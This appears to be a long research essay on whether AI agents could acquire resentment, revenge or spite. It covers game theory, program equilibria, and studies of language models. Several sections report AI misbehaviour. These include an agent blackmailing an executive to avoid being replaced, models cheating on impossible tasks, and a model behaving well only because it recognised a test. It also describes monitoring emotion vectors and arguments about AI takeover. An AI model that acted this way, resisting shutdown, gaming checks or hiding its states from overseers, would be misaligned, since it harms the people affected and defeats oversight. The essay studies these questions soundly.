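People who punished only to deter would not pay to punish someone who could never find out. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, tested this with 111 men. Each man could entrust 5 Swiss francs to a stranger, the trustee, as could a bystander. The experimenters multiplied the money, and the trustee then returned half of it, a quarter or nothing. Each man then received another 5 francs, which he could use to cut the trustee's payment by two francs for every franc he spent.

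In the open condition, the trustee received a message about any punishment. In the hidden condition, he never learned of it and could not infer it from his final payment, because he didn't know how much he had been given at the start. The men had to pass a quiz showing that they understood this. In a third condition, a computer decided how much the trustee returned, so nobody was to blame.

The men spent more on hidden punishment when the trustee had returned nothing than when he had been fair. They also spent more when he, rather than the computer, had made the choice, so a dislike of unequal payments can't be the whole explanation. Both effects were moderate, at roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. Hidden punishment on behalf of the bystander was weaker but still present. The men punished more in the open condition, which suggests that they also wanted the trustee to know he was being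 punished.

Participants' reports of their own motives were unreliable. On a five-point scale, they rated retribution at 1.75 on average and deterrence at 3.06, but their retribution ratings were unrelated to how much they spent on hidden punishment. Asking an AI system why it punished someone could be equally uninformative.

This is close to resentment as defined earlier, because there is a perceived wrong and a particular target, and the punisher takes a loss with no prospect of return. The experiment doesn't show that the attitude lasts, because each game was with a new stranger. *Does suffering suffice?* attributes the behaviour to "many (though not most) people" and offers another explanation, that people who are used to guarding their reputation keep doing so when nobody can see.

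Anger may matter less than Frank supposed. Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, compared the ultimatum game with the impunity game, in which a responder who refuses loses their own share but the proposer keeps theirs. Proposers offered either an even split or 20%, without knowing which game they were in. Responders refused 33.3% of the unfair offers in the ultimatum game and only 6.5% in the impunity game, although they reported more anger in the impunity game. Frowning, measured by electrodes on their faces, did not predict refusal. These results conflict with earlier work by Yamagishi and colleagues, cited in *Expectations in the Ultimatum Game*, in which people did refuse unfair offers even when refusing cost the proposer nothing.

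If the newer result holds, it counts against the idea that anger simply overrides self-interest, but it leaves the commitment argument mostly intact. The proposers learned only their total score, after all 48 games, so a refusal could not teach them anything. Responders still refused a third of the unfair offers when refusing hurt the proposer, and they seem to have wanted to get even. A reliable preference for getting even makes a threat as credible as a fit of temper does, so an AI could be committed to revenge without having any emotion.

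### Humans as the wrongdoers

An AI agent that negotiates or trades for its owner can meet exploiters too. Training could give it a disposition to retaliate if it practised against opponents that learned to leave vengeful agents alone. A company might also build one in, since a purchasing agent known to pursue every cheat, even at a loss, would probably lose less to cheats. Neither route requires a body or an evolutionary history. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes (2023) proposes that even humans enforce norms using general learning abilities and skills they pick up from their culture, rather than a specialised inborn mechanism. She presents this as a framework for testing, not as a proven account.

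Once an agent has such a disposition, people could trigger it. Someone who deletes the agent, overworks it or lies to it may frustrate its goals, and the agent might see this as similar to being cheated in a trade. The bargaining theory suggests that some of these acts would anger the agent more than others, because an agent gets angry when it is treated worse than it expected. An agent that expected to run for only an hour has no grounds for anger when someone then shuts it down. Deception is more likely to provoke anger, particularly a broken promise, because the promise led the agent to expect better treatment.

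In *Careful how you treat today's AI*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2019) argues that machines with human psychological abilities might become able to suffer, and that people may not notice because there is no clear test for suffering. A machine that people had made to suffer might then feel entitled to revenge. Agar suggests treating even unfeeling systems with this in mind, since bad habits take time to unlearn.

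Agar holds that animals suffer but cannot take revenge, so his argument needs something more than suffering to explain revenge. The deterrence theory could help, since it gives a reason for a disposition to retaliate to develop, but it would apply equally to a machine that felt nothing.

*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* makes a related argument that doesn't involve resentment. An AI may end up with wants that its developers never intended, and some of these may take very little to satisfy. If people refuse them anyway, they give the AI a reason to work against them when it could have cooperated. The essay recommends satisfying such wants as long as this carries little risk and nobody has caught the AI behaving dangerously.

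### How training could produce spite

Retaliation is a response to a wrong, while spite harms someone who has done nothing wrong. In *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024) instead define spite by its motive, as harm done for its own sake, and punishment as harm meant to change the target's behaviour. They let 346 people give up one point to add three points to a supposed partner's score or remove three from it. People tended to be generous, but less so after hearing that earlier players had been spiteful than after hearing that they had been generous.

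Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict involving advanced AI, use a still broader definition. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. This includes vengefulness. They worry that spite makes conflict more attractive. If a fight would leave each side 10 points worse off, an agent that counts half of its enemy's loss as a gain will treat the fight as a loss of only 5. They identify four ways in which training could produce such an agent.

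1. Spite can serve as a commitment device. In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses face. A driver who is known not to mind a crash, provided the other driver suffers too, will usually get the road. Training on many games of this kind could favour agents with that preference.
2. It can be a shortcut to a high score. Suppose developers keep whichever agent finishes first. An agent with 10 points and a rival on 12 can win by paying 1 to destroy 4 of the rival's points, since it then leads by 9 to 8. Agents that simply like harming rivals will do well in such contests.
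3. An agent can copy it from people. If the humans who provide examples often retaliate when it doesn't benefit them, a wish to harm offenders may be what best predicts their behaviour.
4. It can come from faulty generalisation. Suppose agents learn to cooperate under a threat of permanent punishment for any defection. If nobody defects, nobody carries out the threat, so training never penalises its harshness. The first defection after release could then set off a punishment that no one has tested.

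Macé and colleagues acknowledge an important limit to the first route. In models of how preferences evolve, selection doesn't favour caring about others' gains and losses if nobody can observe that preference. If opponents can't tell a vengeful agent from a calm one, the vengeful agent loses by taking revenge and gets nothing in return.

Their remedies include scoring agents on their own results instead of their rank, replacing some zero-sum games, filtering the human examples, and searching for situations that provoke spite so that training can penalise it. The main difficulty is distinguishing spite from justified punishment, because the two can look identical and they want agents to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes. Removing spite might also make a well-intentioned AI easier to bully, though they expect only a small effect. The analysis is theoretical, and they are not confident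 that their remedies would work on an AI whose goals had already gone wrong.

### Whether this leads to hostility

The theory that predicts revenge also predicts when it should stop. *The Neural Systems of Forgiveness* reports that, among more than 350 students in romantic relationships, those who saw their partner as more likely to exploit them were less forgiving. The value of the relationship mattered in combination with that risk. Forster, Billingsley and colleagues found in *Experimental evidence that apologies promote forgiveness by communicating relationship value* (2021) that apologies help partly by showing that the offender values the relationship. McCullough and colleagues add that compensation makes an apology more convincing, and that revenge serves much less purpose once the offender can do no more harm.

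An AI with both systems would therefore have reasons to make peace with people who treated it better. As long as it depended on them for computers and electricity, it would gain a lot from the relationship. If it became powerful enough not to need them, it would lose that reason for peace, but it would also have no need to deter people who could no longer harm it. The danger would be greatest between these two stages, when the AI gained little from people who could still delete it.

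Training would not necessarily supply both systems. Forgiveness is useful because it preserves valuable relationships, and an agent trained only on brief encounters with strangers would have none to lose. Its retaliation would not necessarily be proportionate either. In the earlier example, a penalty of 30 instead of 5 would deter the exploiter even if it expected retaliation only slightly more than one time in ten, so deterrence alone favours threatening harsh penalties. The risk of counter-revenge and the value of the relationship keep penalties down, but an agent that nobody can hit back at has less to fear. Forgiving can also be a mistake. *To Blame or to Forgive?* points out that an exploiter may fake remorse to continue exploiting, so an AI that people had repeatedly reassured and then deceived would have good reason to discount the next apology.

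To become hostile to humans in general, an AI would also have to extend its resentment from the person who wronged it to everyone like them. McCullough and colleagues limit their model to individuals, though Crisp and Meleady (2013) argue in a commentary that it could usefully be extended to relations between groups. People do sometimes retaliate against others in a wrongdoer's group. In a blood feud, a family avenges a killing on the killer's relatives, who may have had nothing to do with it. Feuds tend to become less common where courts take over punishing offenders, which suggests that an AI with some other means of redress would have less use for revenge.

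## The case that these responses belong to evolved animals

Some writers think that feelings of fairness and resentment helped one line of animals to trade favours and deter cheats, but that an AI with the same problems could solve them by other means. Similarly, salmon and ships both navigate, but salmon find the river where they hatched partly by smell, while ships find port by satellite. Writers who accept this view disagree about whether it is good news.

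### Without a drive to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019) that fears of an AI takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and it doesn't supply the goal. Natural selection is competitive, and it gave humans both reasoning and a desire to beat rivals and collect resources. An AI that engineers built for another purpose could have the reasoning without the desire.

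The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun make a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal win fights but don't make it want to fight. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight over mates. Since both sexes are intelligent, Zador and LeCun conclude that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

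AI systems may yet go through natural selection, however. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that it will give them drives for self-preservation and dominance. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that developers choose which systems to copy, much as breeders choose which dogs to mate, and can favour docile ones. But Boudry accepts in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that Darwinian selection can produce selfish creatures in software too, so the reassurance depends on developers doing the selecting. Developers, like breeders, can also select only for what they can observe, and an AI might behave docilely for reasons they don't know about.

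Another objection is that an AI could have a reason to harm people without any drive to dominate them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Quillette, says, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." An AI with an ordinary task might resist being switched off, or take resources that people need, without hating anyone. Boudry considers this argument speculative. But if it is even partly right, an AI that felt no rivalry or desire for revenge could still have other reasons to harm people.

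### Without a sense of fairness

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) start from a similar view of evolution and reach the opposite conclusion. In the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they discuss the hope that an AI would value fairness because cheating would ruin its reputation. Their main reply, in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, uses curiosity as the example. People investigate strange things partly because they enjoy finding out. A different kind of mind could learn what it needed without that enjoyment, by estimating what information is likely to be worth and setting aside some time for oddities because these have occasionally proved useful.

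Soares and Yudkowsky think that the same holds for honour, friendship and most of human psychology. Applied to fairness, the argument has five steps.

1. Fair dealing often pays, because partners return favours and other people hear about cheats.
2. Evolution could not easily produce an animal that kept its word only when its reputation was at stake, because the benefits of a good reputation come much later. As Soares and Yudkowsky explain in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, it was easier to evolve a general distaste for lying and cheating.
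3. An agent that predicts consequences well doesn't need this distaste. It can work out when keeping its word pays, and keep it then.
4. Such an agent has no reason to acquire the distaste. If all it wants is to make titanium cubes, caring about fairness as well would sometimes cost it cubes, so it would turn down the change.
5. When fair dealing no longer pays, the agent stops.

Resentment could be unnecessary for the same reason. An agent can punish a cheat without being angry, just as a chess player can protect pawns without being fond of them. A calculating AI would be easier to make peace with than a resentful one, because it would stop punishing once punishment was no longer useful. But it would have no scruples about people who could no longer harm or help it.

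Soares and Yudkowsky offer a historical parallel for the fifth step. European powers broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist, much as players defect in the last round of a repeated game. They acknowledge that some Europeans mostly kept their agreements, and that people often cooperate even when they won't meet again. They attribute this to human emotions, which they think an AI need not share.

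### A supplier who is about to retire

Suppose an AI agent buys milk for a chain of shops from a small dairy and pays after each monthly delivery. The agent could hold back £2,000 by inventing a complaint about quality. The dairy would then stop supplying the chain, which would lose £1,000 for each further month the arrangement would have lasted.

If the chance of each further month is *w*, the expected future loss is £1,000 × *w*/(1 − *w*). This exceeds £2,000 when *w* is above 2/3. With *w* at 0.95 it is £19,000, so an agent that cares only about the chain's money pays in full. An agent that also values fairness for its own sake pays in full too, so the two agents' payment records look the same.

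Then the dairy's owner announces that she is retiring after this delivery, and nobody else will ever learn how the agent treated her. The value of *w* is now zero. The calculating agent keeps the £2,000. Suppose the fair agent counts every pound it wrongly withholds as a loss of £1.50. Cheating would gain it £2,000 and cost it £3,000, so it pays. (If it counted each pound as a loss of only 80p, it would cheat as well, so a weak preference for fairness isn't enough.)

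A calculating agent treats fairness only as a means to its other goals, whereas a fair agent values it partly for its own sake. People could tell the two apart only in a situation where cheating really seemed safe to the agent.

Calculated restraint could still last a long time. Thompson (2025) models a superintelligence that wants only to acquire things and finds that it holds back from taking everything under fairly weak conditions. If several such systems compete and people can move between them, each has a reason to treat people tolerably. A single system in control has a stake in what people produce, so it gains more by taxing them than by plundering them. Even a system with no long-term stake may trade instead of stealing if people can withhold future output. All three results require human output to be worth something to the AI. If machines could produce more of the same things from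 the same land and energy, this reason for restraint would disappear.

### Commitment without emotion

The retiring dairy owner would like the agent to commit to paying. Robert Frank argued that emotions help humans make such commitments, but programs can make them by letting others read their code.

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz worked this out in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). A program is a set of instructions, but it is also a file that other programs can read. Suppose two players of a single prisoner's dilemma each submit a program to play for them, and each program can read the other. Both submit this one:

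*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The two programs match, so both cooperate, and each player gets 3 under the payoffs used earlier. If one player submits a different program, the opponent's program defects, and the player who switched gets 1 at best. Neither player can gain by switching, so cooperation is stable even though they meet only once. Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a *program equilibrium*.

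He also proved that programs of this kind can support any outcome the players could reach by choosing their moves, whether or not they randomize, as long as each gets at least what it could secure against opponents trying to hold its payoff down. Readable code can therefore make an unfair agreement binding, such as Ann and Ben's arrangement from the repeated game, which gives Ann 4 on average and Ben 1.5. Ben has no reason to submit a different program, because he would then get no more than 1.

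Matching programs exactly is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy of the program makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't affect how the program runs. Researchers at MIRI avoided this with a program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it.

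Two FairBots cooperate with each other rather than waiting for each other forever. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a formal system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both FairBots cooperate". Their code shows that a proof of this statement would make both cooperate, so the proof exists and they cooperate. This works even if the two FairBots are written in different programming languages.

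Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that runs its opponent instead of looking for proofs. As *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes it, the program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 10%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates without running a simulation and the others copy it. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates only 10% of the time. The defector averages 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, well below the 3 it could have had by cooperating.

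A program could threaten retaliation in the same way, and the threat could be moderate. A comment on *A case for fairness-enforcing irrational behavior* describes agents that sometimes refuse unfair offers, and do so more often as the offers get more unfair. Suppose the proposer wants to keep £7 out of £10. If the responder accepts with probability 0.7, the proposer earns £4.90 on average, slightly less than the £5 from an even split. This removes the incentive to make greedy offers, but agents with slightly different ideas of fairness can still make most of their deals.

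In practice, the code of a language-model agent reveals little about how it will behave, because that depends on billions of weights that nobody can read like a contract. Two copies of one model could check that their weights match, but different instructions or notes could still make them behave differently. Soares and Yudkowsky think that superintelligent systems might understand one another well enough to make binding agreements, but they don't think people could take part. If people can't distinguish an AI that will keep its word from one that won't, they have to treat both alike, so the AI gains nothing by being trustworthy.

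### Agents that can't calculate everything

These arguments assume a calculating agent with more time and information than real agents have. In a talk published as *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, Beren Millidge (2025) suggests that rules such as "thou shalt not steal" are summaries of game theory for people who can't work out every case. Competition among many AI systems could produce similar rules for the same reason.

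Suppose an agent handles 10,000 small deals a day and could safely cheat in ten of them, gaining £5 each time. If checking whether cheating is safe costs a penny per deal, the agent spends £100 to gain £50, so it does better with a fixed rule of honesty. Mistakes strengthen the case for this rule, since an agent that cheats when it wrongly thinks nobody is watching may lose its reputation.

But the same reasoning gives little protection when the stakes are high. A deal worth a million pounds is worth an hour of calculation. An agent that followed the rule only to save effort would therefore reconsider it precisely when betrayal would do the most harm. Millidge allows that AI systems may be clever enough to calculate all the time, in which case they might still cooperate but wouldn't have values in the usual sense.

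A comment on the talk adds that people drop learned habits easily. The commenter used to ask his parents for lifts, but stopped almost immediately when this no longer served him well. He thinks innate drives are much more durable, and that real friendship requires them. If he is right, the important question about an AI is whether its fairness is more like a habit or a drive.

### What training might store

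Training could produce something like a drive to cooperate, because when cooperation is nearly always rewarded, an agent that values it scores about as well as one that calculates each time whether to cooperate. Such a drive would also differ from a human habit, because people keep learning from experience while a language model's weights ordinarily stay fixed after release. A disposition in those weights would not fade just because it was no longer useful, though the model could still reason that it should not act on the disposition in a particular case.

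Soares and Yudkowsky concede that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did, but they doubt that the result would be recognisable as fairness. In an earlier essay, *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares lists some of the details that would have to come out right, such as how far an agent adopts another's goals, how long its patience lasts and which kinds of cheating it notices. An AI might be kind only when there is a smiling human in front of its camera. When it noticed this inconsistency, it could extend its kindness to people it can't see or give up kindness altogether.

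The titanium-cube maker refuses to start caring about fairness because it judges any change to its goals by the goals it already has. An agent that already cared about fairness would refuse to stop for the same reason. Soares would answer that this protects only settled goals, and that training is likely to leave an AI with conflicting ones. That is plausible, but it makes the outcome uncertain and doesn't show that fairness would usually lose. Developers would have a reason to find out how stable such values are before an AI can revise them.

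The argument from evolution is weakest for systems that learn from human text, because they could pick up fairness and resentment from people without having an evolutionary history of their own. In *Will AIs have human-like emotions?*, Soares and Yudkowsky answer that a system can imitate humans very well without being like them inside. They do expect that weaker AIs trained to talk like honourable people may keep their promises. They think this would no longer hold for a superintelligence, and experiments on weaker models can't settle whether they are right.

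## The case that language models take these responses from human writing

A language model has no ancestors that needed to deter cheats, but it learns mostly from text written by people who do. Suppose a story in that text is about a tenant whose landlord has kept her deposit for damage he invented. To predict her next email, a model has to take into account that she is angry with him in particular and that he did it on purpose. If he had mistaken her flat for the one upstairs, she would probably write a different email. A model could therefore learn how people respond to ill will, as opposed to mere injury, without anyone ever having wronged it.

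Soares and Yudkowsky objected that a system can imitate people very well without being like them inside. Researchers can now partly check this by measuring and altering what happens inside a model while it writes.

### The model and the character it plays

Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, explain in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) how a text predictor might come to act on a grievance. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to portray many characters, as a novelist does. Later training settles it on one of them, a helpful AI assistant, by rewarding the answers that such a character would give. Developers can't specify what the assistant should do in every situation. Where they haven't, the model does what a character of that kind probably would, and many of the characters it learned to portray are human.

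Several odd results fit this account. In one, researchers trained a model to put security flaws into code, and it began to express a wish to harm humans in unrelated conversations, though nobody had trained it to do that. A programmer who secretly plants flaws is more likely than most to be malicious, and the model seems to have taken on the rest of that character too. When researchers included an open request for insecure code in the training prompts, the effect disappeared, because writing such code on request is not a sign of malice.

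In another test, Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with half a sentence about hiding its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", a common goal for the AI in stories about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that anything in the model's later training encouraged that goal.

They expect the same to apply to resentment. If the assistant believes people have mistreated it, for example by making it do menial work it never agreed to, the model may portray it as resenting its developer or humanity as a whole. Such an assistant might sabotage its developer out of revenge. The assistant wouldn't have to be conscious, because the model only has to predict that a character in the assistant's position would feel wronged. Marks and colleagues predict this behavior but don't claim to have observed it.

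Human writing also includes nurses who stay calm with abusive patients and victims who forgive. The account therefore implies that a model can produce resentment, but whether it does will depend on the character training has selected and that character's situation.

### The Bing chatbot

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and it threatened some early users. One of them, a student named Marvin von Hagen, had posted the chatbot's confidential instructions online. When he asked the chatbot for its opinion of him, it searched the web, found what he had done and called him a threat. It told him it would not harm him unless he harmed it first. Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations.

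This has two of the four parts of resentment, a perceived wrong and a named target. The third, a lasting attitude, was present only in the sense that a search could revive the complaint, because von Hagen's posts were still online. The chatbot itself did not remember him. The fourth, a willingness to retaliate even at a loss to oneself, is missing, since the chatbot lost nothing by threatening him. We also can't tell from the words alone whether anything like anger produced them.

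### Finding emotions inside a model

As a language model reads or writes, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for each piece of text. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) searched the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for patterns that correspond to emotions. They proceeded as follows.

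1. They listed 171 words for emotions. The list includes "resentful", "spiteful" and "vengeful".
2. They had Claude write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, or 1,200 stories per emotion. In one topic, someone accuses a student of plagiarism, and in another a neighbour wants to install a fence. The instructions banned the emotion word and its synonyms, so the feeling had to come across through what the characters did, said and thought.
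3. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations for each emotion, using a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
4. They subtracted the average across all the emotions. If "desperate" stories averaged (5, 2, 1) and all stories together averaged (3, 2, 2), the difference would be (2, 0, −1). The real lists are far longer.
5. They removed patterns that also varied in emotionally neutral conversations, since these probably had nothing to do with emotion.

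The result for each word is an *emotion vector*, and researchers can measure how strongly it is present at any point in a text. The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user claimed to feel great after taking a painkiller, the "terrified" vector was stronger for a dose of 8,000 mg than for 1,000 mg. When a user complained that a coworker had been promoted for a project the user had built alone, the "angry" and "loving" vectors were both active just before the reply, the second perhaps because the model was about to write a sympathetic reply.

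A vector could be present without affecting the model's behaviour, so Sofroniew and colleagues also used *steering*. They added a multiple of the vector to the model's activations as it ran, or subtracted one, and compared the resulting behaviour. A strength of 0.05 means the added vector is 5% as long as a typical activation. When they added the "hostile" vector while the model read about possible tasks, the model became less likely to choose those tasks.

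### Steering a model toward blackmail

In the main experiment, the model plays Alex, an AI agent that handles email at a fictional company. Alex learns from the emails that the company is about to replace it with another system and that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge of the replacement, is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues recorded how often Alex blackmailed Johnson, with and without steering at strength 0.05.

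| Change to the model | Trials with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| "Desperate" added | 72% |
| "Calm" subtracted | 66% |
| "Desperate" subtracted, or "calm" added | 0% |

The 22% is for this one scenario, although Anthropic's shorter summary of the research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), gives it as the rate across a set of similar scenarios.

Adding a little of the "angry" vector raised the blackmail rate, which peaked at a strength of about 0.025 and then fell. At 0.1, Alex told the whole company about the affair, so it had nothing left to threaten Johnson with. One of these messages included the words "Let him BURN." Subtracting the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, apparently because Alex had fewer moral reservations. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced it, so an unpleasant emotion isn't enough by itself to cause blackmail.

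In one steered trial, Alex concluded that threatening Johnson was its only chance to survive. This kind of desperation differs from resentment because the hostility is only a means to survive, so the agent has no reason to harm Johnson once he drops the plan.

The strong-anger result comes closer to resentment. Alex accused Johnson by name of destroying what the company stood for, and hurt him in a way that gave up its own leverage. But Sofroniew and colleagues think that extreme anger had disrupted Alex's planning, so it may not have knowingly given up its leverage for revenge. Strongly subtracting "calm" often had the same effect, with Alex emailing the whole company about the affair. The experimenters also induced the anger themselves, so the result doesn't show whether mistreatment would ever produce that much anger in the model.

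Anger also appeared without steering, and the paper's examples concern harm to other people. In one, a user wanted features to keep young, low-income players spending money on a game of chance. The "angry" vector was active while the model reasoned about the harm this would do, and it weakened as the model refused. Something similar happened when a request involved making children addicted to a product. In these examples, the anger led to nothing worse than a refusal. Strawson would call it indignation, since the wrong is to someone else.

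Sofroniew and colleagues ran the blackmail tests on an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic says the released version rarely behaves this way, but Sofroniew and colleagues explain that this version was too aware of being in a test to blackmail anyone in this scenario. An agent that behaves well because it recognises a test might behave differently when it believes the situation is real.

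### Whether the anger lasts

The emotion vectors mostly follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words, whether it belongs to the user, the assistant or a character in a story. If the model stops to write a story about a jealous prince, the vectors reflect his jealousy until the story ends. By contrast, someone who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence.

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a more lasting emotional state. They trained a detector on conversations in which a character had an emotion but hid it or talked about something else. The detector did much better than chance on similar conversations. But on ordinary documents it responded most to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training examples. They found no good evidence of a lasting mood, but their methods may have missed one.

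The model can still look back at earlier text. In one test, a user said their marriage had been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then described an anniversary party in the same words either way. Activity in the model's later layers still differed between the two versions while it read about the party, and the difference was pronounced just before the reply. A grievance could affect behaviour in the same way as long as it remained in the text or in saved notes.

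The vectors also don't seem suited to representing a grudge against a particular person. Each is an average over stories in which different characters have the emotion for different reasons, so the averaging should remove most of what is specific to one target. Strong activation of the "resentful" vector would suggest that resentment matters to the passage, but its target would have to come from the surrounding text.

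### Other models and a criticism

If emotion vectors come from human writing, models from other companies should have them too. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports similar vectors in two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In both, the main difference among the vectors was between pleasant and unpleasant emotions, as it was in Claude. The correlation with this pleasantness dimension reached 0.76 in one model and 0.83 in the other, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

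Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, tested a version of Google's Gemma that had only been pretrained. The emotion vectors formed much the same pattern and similar families of emotions. This supports the claim that a model acquires these vectors before anyone trains it to be an assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues likewise found broadly similar vector activity in Claude before and after its later training, although that training made "spiteful" weaker and "brooding" stronger.

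Hollowell doesn't count the second dimension, from calm to excited emotions, as replicated, because it matched only under some conditions. At least 52% of the vectors were most active on pieces of text that carried no concept. In documents containing the emotion's name, the vector responded most strongly to that word only 6.1% of the time. Claude wrote the stories for this study too, so the patterns may partly reflect how Claude writes about emotion. Neither replication's findings on how the vectors are arranged show that adding desperation would make these models blackmail anyone.

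A more basic criticism is that the vectors do too little to count as emotions. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares them with what neuroscientists know about emotion in animals and people. A human emotion has no single, uniform signature in the brain, whereas Claude's vectors are distinct and consistent. An emotion also reorganises a living creature's attention, its motivation and how quickly it makes decisions, while the vectors only change what the model writes.

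The criticism is reasonable if "emotion" means what it means in biology. A functional emotion, as the term is used here, only has to shape behaviour as an emotion does, and the "desperate" vector did so in the blackmail test. But while a furious person finds it hard to think about anything else and may stay furious all afternoon, a model's anger could be gone by the next paragraph unless something in the text brings it back.

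### Agents with a bad job

None of these experiments tested whether treating an agent badly changes its attitude. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and his colleagues Alex Imas and Jeremy Nguyen tested this in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (2026). They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Each agent was "Worker C" in a team of four and had to summarise a technical document. The experimenters varied four things.

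- *The work.* The manager either accepted the summary quickly with clear feedback or sent adequate work back five or six times. Each time, the only explanation was that it still didn't fully meet the requirements.
- *The pay.* The four workers received equal credits, or unequal credits based on performance, on a coin toss or on favouring a system that a human operated.
- *The manager.* Some managers were respectful and others were curt.
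- *The stakes.* Half of the agents heard that weak performers might be shut down and replaced.

Hall and colleagues tested all 32 combinations. Afterwards each agent rated its agreement with political statements from 1 to 7. The statements covered unions, inequality, redistribution, whether success reflects merit, what companies owe to AI systems and whether the system is legitimate.

Agents whose work the manager kept rejecting expressed less faith in the system. They agreed more, for example, that society needs radical restructuring. The average shift was 2 to 5% of the scale, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 of a point, though Futurism wrote that such agents became more likely to "spout Marxist theories". The largest effect, in Claude, was 0.6 standard deviations. If the answers followed a bell curve, an agent with repetitive work would show less faith than one with easy work about two times in three.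 An effect can be this large in standard deviations but small in points when answers vary little between sessions. Claude also became more favourable to unions and redistribution, while the other two models did not.

Unequal pay and a rude manager made no big difference. This doesn't fit well with the idea that models simply copy human reactions, since many people would resent losing pay on a coin toss. But credits may have meant little to an agent that had nothing to spend them on. In the repetitive work, the manager also kept rejecting good summaries without a proper reason, so the experiment can't separate a response to repetition from a response to arbitrary treatment.

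In a smaller follow-up of 320 sessions, Hall and colleagues asked agents to write a note for a future instance of themselves. The notes rarely mentioned politics, but they almost always described the working conditions. One Gemini agent told its successor to "remember the feeling of having no voice". New agents then read the notes and did the easy version of the job. Those that read notes from the repetitive job expressed more radical views on average, even though nobody had treated them badly. The effect is preliminary, and the experimenters had asked for the notes.

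The repeated rejections could count as a perceived wrong, and the notes gave the attitude a way to persist. But the survey measured views about society and the system, not about the manager who had rejected the work. A worker whose bad job convinces her that capitalism is unjust may not resent her boss. Hall and colleagues also did not measure whether the agents worked less hard or sabotaged anything, so the experiment provides no evidence that they would accept a loss to retaliate. Evidence of grudges against particular partners has to come from experiments in which agents meet the same partner repeatedly.

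### Whether it matters that the model is playing a part

The model may only be repeating a familiar script. The blackmail scenario gives Alex an enemy, a secret and a deadline minutes away, as a thriller would. A model trained on many thrillers could produce the threat because it comes next in the story. Overworked agents that write about unions might likewise be following the script of the exploited worker. Hall and colleagues accept that their agents were role-playing in a sense, and they saw signs in the output that some had detected they were in a study.

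Sofroniew and colleagues reply that a model does its work by playing the assistant, so whatever shapes the character also shapes what the model does. An AI agent's commands go to real email and bank accounts, and a blackmail letter it sends does the same damage even if it was playing a part. The emotion also needn't show in what the model writes. When the researchers gave the model impossible programming tasks, adding desperation made it cheat more often, and in one example its written reasoning stayed composed throughout.

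This reply refutes the claim that performed emotions are harmless, but it doesn't show that they are as stable as a person's, and the objection is strongest on that point. A person can carry a grievance from a family dinner to a business meeting, but a model following a script may stop acting resentful when the conversation no longer resembles the story it was following. Researchers could test this by giving an agent a reason to resent someone, then moving it to a dull, unrelated task where it could harm that person only by making itself worse off.

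The persona account also suggests ways to prevent resentment. Marks and colleagues propose adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training text and not using AI systems in ways that no plausible character would accept. They cite an experiment in which models trained on more descriptions of badly behaved AI later behaved worse, while those trained on more descriptions of well-behaved AI behaved better. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring emotion vectors so that a surge of desperation or anger triggers a closer check.

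Sofroniew and colleagues warn that a model trained simply not to express anger might learn to hide it instead. Marks and colleagues see a similar risk in training an assistant to deny that its interests matter. The model might infer that the assistant character doesn't believe the denial and is lying under pressure, which would be another reason to portray the character as resentful.

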